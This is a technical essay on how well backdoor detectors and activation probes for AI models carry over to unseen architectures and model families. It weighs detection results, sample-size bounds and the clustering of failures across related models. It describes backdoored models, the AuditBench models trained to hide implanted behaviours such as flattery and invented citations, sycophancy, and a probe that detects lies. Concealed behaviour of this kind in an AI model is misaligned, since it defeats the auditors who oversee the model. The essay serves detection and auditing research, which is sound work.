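| Task | MobileNetV2: MNTD / ARCGEN | ShuffleNetV2: MNTD / ARCGEN | EfficientNetB0: MNTD / ARCGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.57 / 0.94 | 0.52 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.62 |
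| Handwritten digits | 0.61 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.79 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.75 |

The gains are large in most cases, and the comparison is fair in that both detectors train on the same models. On larger photographs from ImageNet, ARCGEN trained on three convolutional networks and reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88 on three vision transformers, which process images very differently. However, it has to be retrained for any task with a different number of classes, so a detector for classifiers of 43 traffic signs can't check a classifier of ten digits.

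Yang and colleagues also removed parts of ARCGEN to see which ones mattered. On traffic signs, the complete detector had an AUC of 0.87 over all six architectures. Without the sample-level loss it was 0.86, and without the distribution-level loss 0.84. Without either, it fell to 0.74, about the same as MNTD's 0.75. Either loss alone therefore provides most of the improvement, and a laboratory that can't plant identical backdoors in every architecture would lose little by using only the distribution-level loss from the discriminator.

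### Eight combinations of architectures

The most useful evidence on how many architectures a detector needs comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues varied the training set. They used eight combinations of two, three or four architectures, again with traffic signs and the patch backdoor. ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 were never in the training set, so their scores are comparable across all eight:

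| Training architectures | ARCGEN on ShuffleNetV2 | ARCGEN on EfficientNetB0 | MNTD on EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
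| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on more architectures generally helps, because three did better than two on average. On the two architectures left out of every training combination, ARCGEN's mean AUC is 0.77 with two training architectures, 0.83 with three and 0.82 with four. But the advantage of three over two comes entirely from the pair in the first row. The other pairs average 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the triples.

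Which architectures are in the training set matters far more than how many there are. Average AUC ranges from 0.57 to 0.88 across pairs of architectures and from 0.73 to 0.93 across triples, while going from two architectures to three changes the overall mean by only about 0.05. Training on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 alone gave an AUC of 0.83 on EfficientNetB0, and training on all four architectures gave 0.73.

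MobileNetV2 seems to be the most valuable member. Adding it to Simple CNN and SENet18 raised the AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.49 to 0.73, and adding it to the first triple raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.73. A plausible reason is that EfficientNet consists largely of MobileNetV2's basic block, with an addition from SENet. The best combination includes both MobileNetV2 and SENet18.

Simple CNN had the opposite effect. Adding it to the best triple lowered ARCGEN's AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.90 to 0.73, and adding it to ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 lowered that AUC from 0.83 to 0.76. MNTD's scores also fell in both cases, so the alignment method isn't the only cause. Perhaps forcing a very simple network to share features with several complex ones discards signals that the complex ones have in common. Yang and colleagues leave the question to future work.

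EfficientNetB0 may also be a hard target for reasons unrelated to the training set. Yang and colleagues ran MM-BD, a detector that doesn't learn from training models, and its AUC on EfficientNetB0 was 0.49 for traffic signs and 0.45 for small photographs, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 on ResNet18. But ARCGEN reached 0.90 on EfficientNetB0 with the right three training architectures, so a detector can find backdoors in EfficientNetB0 without having trained on it.

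### What six architectures can show

Six architectures are enough to show that adding a training architecture doesn't always help, because a single counterexample disproves the rule. The results are also good evidence that ARCGEN outperforms its two baselines. The eight combinations produce 26 comparisons on unseen architectures, and ARCGEN has the highest AUC in all of them. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same six architectures, but a consistent lead of this size is unlikely to be luck.

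These results can't show how many architectures are enough. All eight combinations come from the same four architectures, and they include every possible triple but only three of the six possible pairs. Each added architecture also adds 512 training models, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more architectures from the effect of more models. A fairer test would keep the total number of models fixed, such as by comparing two architectures with 768 models each to three with 512 each.

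The sample is also far too small to estimate a failure rate. Suppose a detector passes on an architecture if its AUC there is at least 0.85. The best triple passes on all three of its unseen architectures, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.96 and 0.90. Three passes out of three from a random draw would only rule out a failure rate above 63% at 95% confidence. Even that bound doesn't hold here, because this triple was picked as the best of eight after the results were known.

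The hypothetical laboratory, with its six model families, is in much the same position. It could fit its detector on five families, test it on the sixth and repeat this for each family, as Xu and colleagues did with their architectures. But with five clean and five backdoored models per family, an AUC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.15. The laboratory could detect a complete failure on one family but could hardly rank the detector's performance on the others.

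To rule out a 10% failure rate on new architectures, a tool would have to pass on all 29 of 29 randomly drawn architectures it hadn't seen. This is feasible for small image classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained 1,536 models in 48 hours on eight graphics cards, so training 512 models for each of 29 architectures would take about 19 days on the same machines.

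## Adapting a tool to each new model with a little of its data

A tool can learn what all models have in common from the training models, then fit the rest to each target model with a small amount of that model's data. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of face recognition, where one network often extracts facial features for everybody and a final layer, different for each user, learns to name that user's friends. For a probe, the shared part might be ten directions in activation space that tend to carry signs of error, and only the ten weights would have to be fitted to each target.

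Suppose a laboratory has a million candidate probes in 50,000 groups of 20, and a group works on a model if at least one of its probes makes no mistakes on it. By the list formula, choosing among all million probes for a new model, with an error of at most 10% at 95% confidence, requires 169 labelled answers from that model. If the laboratory already has a group that works, it chooses among only 20 probes and needs 60 answers. To find a group that fails on at most 10% of models, it needs about 139 training models, assuming it can tell exactly which groups work on each. It then needs 109 fewer labelled answers from each new model.

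### Baxter's bound for both levels

In practice the laboratory can't tell exactly which groups work, because it sees only m labelled answers from each of its n training models. Baxter proved how large both numbers have to be. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group's average error on new tasks is at most ε above its average on the training data if

n ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8C₁/δ) and m ≥ (256/(nε²)) ln(8C₂/δ),

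and both numbers are at least 64/ε². (A group's error on a task is the error of its best member.) C₁ is roughly the number of groups that differ noticeably in how well they suit tasks. C₂ is roughly the number of noticeably different ways to pick one rule per training task, with all the rules from the same group.

The second formula has n in the denominator, so if ln C₂ grows more slowly than n, each additional task reduces the number of examples needed from each task. For neural-network features, Baxter finds that the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to b, a measure of how complicated the possible features are. The number of examples per task grows like a + b/n, where a is the number needed if the right features are already known. Baxter also reports that he and a colleague trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters, then kept it fixed while successfully learning to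 recognize 2,600 others.

But the constants make the formulas useless for planning. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C₁ = 1, its smallest possible value, the first formula gives about 130,000 training tasks. A standard inequality for one fixed candidate gives 150. *Margin-Based Transfer Bounds for Meta Learning with Deep Feature Embedding* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2020) derives a later bound for classifiers that put a new final layer on a frozen feature network. One term of the bound shrinks like 1/√n and another like 1/√m. Even in the most favourable case, with two classes, a VC dimension of 1 and unlimited data per task, the bound does not fall below 100% until there are about 215,000 tasks.

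### Three answers from each model

Baxter's theorem requires enough examples per task to judge how well a group suits that task. Aliakbarpour and colleagues asked how few examples per task are enough when the number of tasks is unlimited. In their main case, a shared linear map reduces d input numbers to k numbers, and each task has its own linear classifier on those k numbers. If some map allows a perfect classifier on every task, the minimum is k + 2 labelled examples per task. With k + 1, learning is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

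The case k = 1 shows why. The map places each of a model's answers at a point on a line, and the model's own classifier cuts the line somewhere and labels one side "wrong". Any two labelled points can be fitted by some cut, so two answers per model are never evidence against a map. Three answers can be, because no single cut fits labels that run right, wrong, right along the line. Aliakbarpour and colleagues' method picks the map for which this happens on the fewest training models. It happens more often with a bad map than with a good one, even though three answers are far too few to fit a reliable classifier for any one model.

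The method needs many training models, and the number grows like dk² (ln(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2). For a probe that reads 4,096 activations, with k = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 50 million models if the unstated constant is 1. The constant is inside the power, so a constant of 2 would multiply the total by eight. If the laboratory knows in advance which side of the cut means "wrong", two answers per model are enough, and the number of models falls to about 940,000. Fitting a classifier to a new model still takes about k/ε² labelled answers from that model, or 100 in this example.

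More data per model reduces the number of models dramatically. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that t tasks can share a map and reach an average error within ε of the best possible when each task supplies roughly (dk/t + k)/ε² examples. This holds for t > k and doesn't require a perfect classifier to exist. They also show that a method for t + 1 fixed tasks can be turned into one that learns from t tasks and then handles a new one. The next table sets all constants to 1 and uses d = 4,096, k = 10 and ε = 0.1:

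| Models, including the new one | Labelled answers from each |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 410,000 |
| 60 | 69,000 |
| 600 | 7,800 |
| 6,000 | 1,700 |
| No limit | 1,000 |

Sharing a k-dimensional map saves no data until there are more than k models, because any ten unrelated classifiers can share a ten-dimensional map. Beyond that point, the data needed to find the map, dk, is split among all the models, while each model needs the same amount of data as before to fit its own k weights. With 60 models, most of each model's 69,000 answers still go towards finding the map.

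These figures assume the worst possible data distribution, and real activations are much easier to learn from. Bakker and Louizos fitted ordinary probes on about 470 to 600 trivia questions per model, and most of the probes reached an AUC above 0.9 on the model they were fitted on. The table's overall trend is therefore more useful than its exact figures. A laboratory with 60 models gains a lot from collecting more models and comparatively little from hoping the target will need only a handful of labels.

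### Finding the activations that matter

The count can be far lower if the shared part is simpler. In Wang and Honorio (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Meta Sparse Regression*, the outcome is a weighted sum of p input numbers plus noise, and only k of the p numbers ever matter. Those k are the same for every task, although their weights vary. The training tasks have to reveal which k they are. With l examples from each task, the number of tasks required is on the order of

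(k log p) / l.

For a probe that reads 4,096 activations, 20 of which matter, k log p is 20 × 8.3, or 166. With ten labelled answers from each model, the formula gives 17 models. With two answers from each, it gives 84 models, and with 60 models, it gives three answers from each. Doubling the number of activations to 8,192, with ten answers from each model, raises the number of models only from 17 to about 18.

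Wang and Honorio leave the constant unspecified, so 17 is not a requirement. If the constant were 10, the figure would be 167. They do prove that the rate can't be improved. With fewer than some constant times k log p examples in total, every method gets the answer wrong more often than not.

Once the laboratory knows the 20 activations, it needs fewer labelled answers to adapt the tool to a new model. If ten of the 20 matter on that model, it needs on the order of 10 × ln 10, or 23, labelled answers. Starting from all 4,096 activations, it would need on the order of 10 × ln 4,096, or 83.

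The method pools all the data and runs the lasso, an ordinary regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. This works because each task's weights equal a common set of weights plus a deviation that averages to zero over tasks. If an activation signaled errors on half the models and correct answers on the other half, its effect would cancel out in the pooled data, but Wang and Honorio's assumptions rule such activations out.

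The theorem guarantees that the lasso keeps no irrelevant activations, but a large enough penalty would do this by discarding every activation. The penalty must be small to keep the relevant ones, but when weights vary between models, the theorem requires a penalty that grows like √(k⁵l³ log p / T), where T is the number of tasks. In the example, with every other quantity set to 1, bringing this below 1 would take about 27 billion models. Wang and Honorio report that the much smaller penalty normally used for a single regression was sufficient in their simulations. The figure of 17 is therefore a plausible guide when models have nearly the same weights, but the theorem gives little support for it otherwise.

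### Why a probe doesn't fit the next model

All of these results depend on the input numbers having the same meaning on every model, which isn't true of language models from different makers. Rotating the main stream of activations in a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's text essentially unchanged. Training can therefore settle on any orientation, and two models can represent the same things along entirely different axes. A list of 20 important activations in one model doesn't help to find the corresponding ones in another.

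Fine-tunes of one base model mostly keep the base's coordinates, so an introspection adapter can be applied directly to a new fine-tune. Applying a tool across model families requires working out how the two models' coordinates correspond.

This adaptation requires no labels, because the laboratory can feed the same sentences to both models and compare the activations. Each sentence gives thousands of numbers from each model, far more than the single yes or no in a label. Four systems published between June and November 2026 use unlabelled text in this way.

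### Angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos choose a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and feed them to every model. For each new example, they join the activations from all layers into one long list and measure the angle between that list and each anchor's list. With 300 anchors, the 131,072 numbers from Llama-3.1-8B become 300 angles. Rotating the activations doesn't change the angles, and models of any width or depth produce the same number of angles. A new model only has to process the anchors once.

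When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the average AUC on trivia tasks was 0.48. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so some probes were consistently wrong on the other model. With angles, the average was 0.94.

They then tested every pair in a pool of six models on trivia and safety monitoring, and every pair in a pool of four on mathematics. For each target, they chose the source probe that did best on the other source models. The transferred probe kept 91% of the same-model probe's advantage over chance at predicting which trivia answer was correct, 85% at predicting whether a completion was unsafe, and 88% at predicting, from the first 128 tokens, whether a mathematical solution would be correct.

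The losses from transferring a probe look smaller in AUC than they would in use. On BeaverTails, a collection of risky prompts, the same-model probe had an AUC of 0.95 and the transferred probe had 0.86. At a threshold that flags 10% of safe completions, the same-model probe caught 82% of unsafe completions, while the transferred probe caught 64%.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every probe trained on another model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on these questions, and across all the trivia tests, probes transferred worse to less accurate models. The same pattern appears within the Llama family. A probe trained on a one-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.95 on the 70-billion version, while a probe trained on the 70-billion version had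 an AUC of 0.51 on the smaller model.

Weak targets don't explain every failure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was outside the original pools, and the trivia probes worked well on it, but the mathematics probe had an AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself. GPT-OSS contained the information, and the angles were available, but the rule learned from another model was wrong for it. Bakker and Louizos suggest that GPT-OSS's architecture may be responsible, since it sends each token through only some of its parts, but results from one model aren't enough to separate the effect of its architecture from that of its other differences.

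### A rotation from 600 sentences

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, estimate the rotation between two models from 600 neutral sentences. They feed the sentences to both models, find the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other (a method called orthogonal Procrustes), and apply the same rotation to the probe. A map fitted on 600 sentences can carry over at most 599 of the 2,560 to 4,096 directions in these models, but this was usually enough.

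The tests covered all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. When the probe classified the prompt, for example as safe or unsafe, it generally kept 94% to 99.5% of the advantage over chance achieved by the same kind of probe trained on the target. On four core tasks, rotated probes beat Bakker and Louizos's method by 0.11 in AUC with ordinary logistic probes and by 0.19 with mean-shift probes. A mean-shift probe points from the average activation of one class to the average of the other. These crude probes usually transferred best. Logistic probes also exploit faint signals that are reliable on the source model but tend not to carry over.

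Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, including small neural networks, with up to 20,000 sentences. These maps matched the target model's activations on the sentences more closely than the rotation did, but the probes that went through them did worse. The flexible maps shrink some directions much more than others, which distorts the directions the probes need by a factor of three to seven. A developer therefore can't rely on a close match instead of testing the probe.

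Transfer also weakened when the label depended on what the target model does. Alpman and Altun tested a probe for sycophancy, meaning that the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The logistic version fell from an AUC of 0.82 on its own model to 0.62 on others. Part of the reason is that the models give in on different prompts. Even a perfect copy of the source probe would predict when the source model gives in, so it would be wrong about the target model on some prompts.

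Alpman and Altun measured how many labels a transferred probe saves by comparing it with probes trained on a few labelled examples from the target model. The transferred probe saved at most four labels on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them. It saved about 20 on two other tasks and 57 on a set of mathematics problems. Whether a prompt is unsafe doesn't depend on which model receives it, so a developer who still has the original labelled prompts can run them through the new model and fit a new probe. Alpman and Altun say this takes few resources and is usually preferable. Transfer is for cases where the labelled data are private or no longer available.

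### One pair of adapters per model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, use several source models at once. Their Universal Activation Bus is a shared 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has one adapter that translates its activations into this space and another that translates back. They trained the space with four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B) on matched text, then froze it. To add a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, they fitted only its two adapters on unlabelled text. They used activations from 100,000 positions in the text, and in further tests 10,000 were nearly enough.

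Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine properties, such as refusal, toxicity and sycophancy, on pooled data from the four source models. The average AUC was 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo. OLMo's lowest AUC was 0.853, for bias, compared with at least 0.956 for bias on every source model.

However, OLMo had already passed a screen. Before building the common space, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model's activations to Llama's and checked whether the map could pick out the matching text among 4,096. They kept the models that succeeded more than half the time. The retained models scored at least 90% and the rejected ones at most 5%. Any conclusion therefore applies only to models that pass the screen. This is a reasonable choice of P because the screen needs no labels and a laboratory can run it on any target before trusting the probe, but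 the laboratory then has no tool for the models that fail.

### A lie detector for other families

The deception probe in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) has the most striking result and the weakest controls. Nyoma had three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, answer questions on 24 facts, once honestly and once falsely as part of a role-play. Nyoma represented each activation by its similarities to 48 anchors, standardized within each model. A probe trained on one model separated lies from honest answers on the other two with a mean AUC of 0.933.

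The role-play instructions made the lying prompts longer than the honest ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer to and from Phi-3 failed or reversed, with the AUC from Qwen to Phi-3 falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 seems unusually sensitive to the padding itself, so Nyoma leaves that case unresolved. In another test, probes trained on role-play lies had to detect lies told in a bluffing game, or the reverse. The mean AUC across model families was 0.82, which suggests that the probes detect more than the wording of one template. However, the experimenter had asked for all of the lies.

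### Most transferred probes come from one model

For a claim about new models, what counts is how many models each probe learned from and how many it met afterwards:

| Study | Source models per probe | Target models | What a target supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and Louizos | 1, chosen from up to 5 | 6 for trivia and safety, 4 for mathematics, plus up to 3 outsiders | 300 or 600 unlabelled prompts |
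| Alpman and Altun | 1 in the main tests | 6 | 600 unlabelled sentences |
| Kim and colleagues | 4, pooled | 1 | Unlabelled text, up to 100,000 positions |
| Nyoma | 1 | 3 | 48 unlabelled prompts, plus test activations for standardizing |

A probe from a single source model often works on the target, even though researchers in this field warn against relying on one model. When it works, the rule needed on the target was already present in the source model, but this doesn't show which source to choose. In Bakker and Louizos's safety test on BeaverTails, the average source gave an AUC of 0.81, and choosing among five sources using their labels raised it to 0.86. Alpman and Altun also averaged the rotated probes of all four or five source models outside the target's family. On tasks with room for improvement, this closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap without any labels from the target.

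The number of targets also limits what these results can show about new models. Alpman and Altun's 30 pairs contain only six different targets. Even if a method had passed on all six, and they had been drawn at random from P, its failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. For OLMo's single pass, the same upper bound is 95%.

### If all models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, offers one explanation for why a probe from one model might work on another. As Bakker and Louizos summarize it, models converge on a common geometry as they become more capable, in which examples related by the same concepts have similar patterns of similarity and difference. The reasoning is that all models learn from data about the same world. A weak model can rely on many different shortcuts, but fewer ways of organizing information are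 good enough for a model that has to do thousands of different tasks well, so competent models should end up with similar ones.

Several of the results above fit this. Probes transferred well to strong models and badly to weak ones. Bakker and Louizos also hid which anchor was which and tried to match anchors between models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, and probes that used this imperfect matching kept more than 90% of their AUC. This is possible only if two models arrange the anchors in very similar ways.

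If the hypothesis were completely true, one training model could be enough. After alignment, every candidate probe would have nearly the same error on every model, and the domain shattering dimension, as Dwork and colleagues define it, would be at most 1. Adapting the tool to a new model would then require only the unlabelled text used for alignment. The number of test models needed would stay the same.

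There are good reasons to doubt that models always converge as they become more capable. Kim and colleagues' screen divided models into those that align with Llama and those that don't, with nothing in between. Gradual convergence would more naturally produce a range of scores, though some of the rejected models might have passed with a different choice of layer. GPT-OSS is also a capable model, and its results matched the other models' on trivia but not on the signs of a correct mathematical solution.

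Alpman and Altun's result about alignment points to a problem with measures of overall similarity, which mostly reflect the directions in which activations vary a lot. A safety probe may depend on a direction in which activations vary very little, and two models can differ in that direction even when they are very similar overall.

The similarity may also arise because today's language models learn from much the same web text and their makers copy each other's recipes. The models could then resemble each other without any tendency towards a single best representation. Both explanations lead to the same prediction for the models tested so far, but to different predictions for a future model trained on unusual data or in an unusual way. Results from six models in four families can't show which explanation is right.

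The hypothesis is about how models represent their inputs, but much of what a safety tool looks for is how one model differs from the others. Sycophancy transferred worse than prompt safety. A backdoor is a more extreme case, because an attacker adds it to one model and pressure towards accuracy would not make other models share it. The laboratory also has no labels from the target for adapting its backdoor detector. It could use unlabelled text to put its 60 models and the target into common coordinates, which might remove some of the differences between its six families. The detector would still have to learn what a backdoor looks like from those 60 models.

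## How many independent models a collection contains

The AI models in most collections are not independent, because developers start from each other's weights, train on the same web text and other models' answers, and copy each other's recipes. A tool's failures therefore tend to cluster in families of related models. This makes the 4.9% upper bound on the failure rate too optimistic for a detector that passes all 60 of the laboratory's test models.

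### The correlation within a family

Suppose a detector has a failure rate of γ, and the laboratory picks two models at random from the same family. If the failures were independent, the detector would fail on both with probability γ². The correlation ρ measures how far the true probability exceeds this:

probability of failing on both = γ² + ργ(1 − γ).

When the correlation ρ between failures on two models in the same family is 0, a failure on one doesn't change the chance of failure on the other. At ρ = 1, the detector either passes on every model in the family or fails on all of them. With a failure rate of 10% and ρ = 0.5, a detector that has failed on one model has a 55% chance of failing on a related one.

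The laboratory estimates the failure rate by averaging over n models. If these come from independently drawn families of m models each, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for n unrelated models, because each model has m − 1 relatives in the collection. The effective number of models is therefore

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 60 models in six families of ten, with ρ = 0.5, this is 60/5.5, or about 11.

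Biologists have the same problem when they compare related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that n species on a family tree usually count as fewer than n observations, and in extreme cases as one. The effective number also depends on what the biologist is estimating. Likewise, ρ depends on the tool as well as on the models. A detector that uses weights might fail on whole families at once, while one that uses only outputs might fail on scattered models in the same collection.

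If the detector passes all 60 tests, putting 10.9 models into the zero-failure formula raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 4.9% to about 24%. Counting only the six families gives about 39%.

The 4.9% is exact if ρ is 0. The 39% is valid for any ρ if the laboratory drew the families independently, because the laboratory could pick one model at random from each family and ignore the rest. The 24% is an approximation, because the effective number gives the correct variance for the average, but the chance of passing all 60 tests also depends on how the failures cluster. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the models in a family get the same result, and otherwise they fail independently. Then ρ is 0.5, but the bound is only 11%. The worst case for ρ = 0.5 is failures in groups of six or seven within a family, which gives a bound of 26%.

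A perfect score also gives no estimate of ρ, since there are no failures to compare. Ten errors all in one family would give an estimate of 1, while ten spread evenly across families would give one close to 0. The laboratory could look at how the failures of earlier, worse versions clustered, but the final version may fail for different reasons.

With ρ = 0.5, the same number of test models can give very different bounds:

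| 60 test models | Effective number | Upper bound if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 families of 10 | 11 | 24% |
| 12 families of 5 | 20 | 14% |
| 30 families of 2 | 40 | 7% |
| 60 families of 1 | 60 | 5% |

Making the families larger hardly helps. Six families of 100 would count as 11.9 models, and the effective number could never exceed 12.

Training models lose value in the same way. If the effective number of models is 10.9 instead of 60, the earlier 17% bound for a detector chosen from 1,000 candidates rises to about 91%.

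### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models with implanted behaviours for testing auditing tools. There are 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers trained them:

- Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it.
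- In each of these pairs, one model learned to hide the behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning on answers with the confessions edited out. The other learned through KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

If the models for each behaviour form a family of four, the 56 models count as 22 independent models at ρ = 0.5 and as 14 at ρ = 1. This makes the benchmark's measurement of a tool less precise. Shenoy and colleagues found that their introspection adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models, or 89%. The standard error of that figure is 4.1 percentage points if the models are independent, 6.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 8.3 at ρ = 1.

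Success seems to cluster by behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent question each model in 16 runs and guess what it was hiding. Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs on the four models that had it, but identified a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

Success also clusters by training method. Averaged over all the auditing tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with KTO. Tools that read or alter a model's internal state raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but lowered it by about four percentage points on KTO-trained models.

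Each model therefore shares its behaviour with three others and its training method with 13 others. If the correlation is 0.5 between models with the same behaviour and 0.1 between models with the same training method, the effective number of independent models is 56/(1 + 3 × 0.5 + 13 × 0.1), or about 15. The weaker correlation matters almost as much as the stronger one because it applies to 13 models instead of three.

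A shared recipe can also give many models the same fault. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models kept writing after their answer and made up the user's next message. Of the 2,240 transcripts where this happened, 2,235 came from KTO-trained models. The cause was a bug in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data and retrained the affected models. A tool fitted on the faulty versions might have learned to recognize the bug.

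Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours. A stricter test would exclude every model with those six behaviours, leaving 32 models and eight behaviours.

All 56 models are fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B, so the sample size for a claim about other base models is one. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B, which raises that sample size to two. Adding these versions doubles the collection to 112 models, but at ρ = 0.5 it raises the effective number of models only from 22 to 25, because they have the same 14 behaviours.

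### Do similar models fail together?

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for a backdoor detector on a large set of language models, but several groups have measured how similar the models are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when pairs of models on a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Across 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

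Shared companies and architectures explain only part of this agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, models of average accuracy that shared neither had an agreement rate of about 40%. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

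Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. Their starting point is an existing measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions, so if they agree on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency is calculated the same way as ρ, but it compares two models' errors across many questions instead of one tool's failures across many models. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives each answer and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

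Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of the trend. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

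These results make it unlikely that ρ is zero for a tool whose success depends on a model's answers, but they are much weaker evidence about backdoor detectors. Two fine-tunes of one base model might make nearly all the same mistakes in chemistry, while only one of them has a backdoor that the detector can find. The detector could also fail on two models with very different answers because the same attacker used the same method on both.

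If every model in P learned from much the same web text, even unrelated models will be similar. This shared background doesn't reduce the effective number for a claim about P, because the next model from P will have it too, but it does for a claim about models trained on other data. Suppose that, for the wider claim, the correlation is 0.5 within families and 0.1 between them. The laboratory's 60 models then count as 60/(1 + 9 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.1), or 5.7. Adding more of today's families could never raise the effective number above ten.

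In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) tested whether models with similar outputs also perform similarly. They gave each model 128 short texts, had it continue each one 32 times, and compared the first four characters of the continuations. They used these comparisons to build family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models, and the trees largely matched the known families. Models from different makers sometimes ended up close together too. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were neighbours, probably because all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

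Yax and colleagues then used the distances to predict the open models' benchmark scores, leaving out one model family at a time. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68. This is better evidence about ρ than shared wrong answers are, because it shows that models with similar outputs also tend to have similar scores on a separate measure. But a tool's failures may not follow the same pattern as benchmark scores.

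### Finding out which models are related

To use the formula, the laboratory has to know which models belong to the same family, and it can't always tell from their names. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

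If the weights are available, the laboratory can test whether two models share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions within their layers. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them and adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the model's output unchanged. Two models that started from different random weights should therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tune mostly keeps its parent's order.

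Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, even when one model had been trained much further. Another version works across architectures and after the weights have been deliberately scrambled, but it doesn't give exact p-values. The laboratory could run it on the 15 pairs of base models behind its six families and merge any families whose base models turn out to be related.

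However, two models count as independent here even if they were trained on identical data from different starting weights, or if one is a smaller model trained to imitate the other's answers. A detector might well fail on both models in such a pair. The test can therefore show that the laboratory has fewer families than it thought, but not that ρ between the remaining families is zero.

Public model hubs contain some very large families. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses lineage to predict the performance of language models, includes an experiment on 143 descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B. As one family, they would count as only two independent models at ρ = 0.5 and about nine at ρ = 0.1.

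The formula also treats all relatives as equally close, which is rarely true. Laufer and colleagues describe a family of 147 models that grew from IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. The base model's 18 direct descendants are 13 compressed copies and five fine-tunes. Ten models from this family could be nearly identical or fairly different, depending on where in the tree the laboratory picked them.

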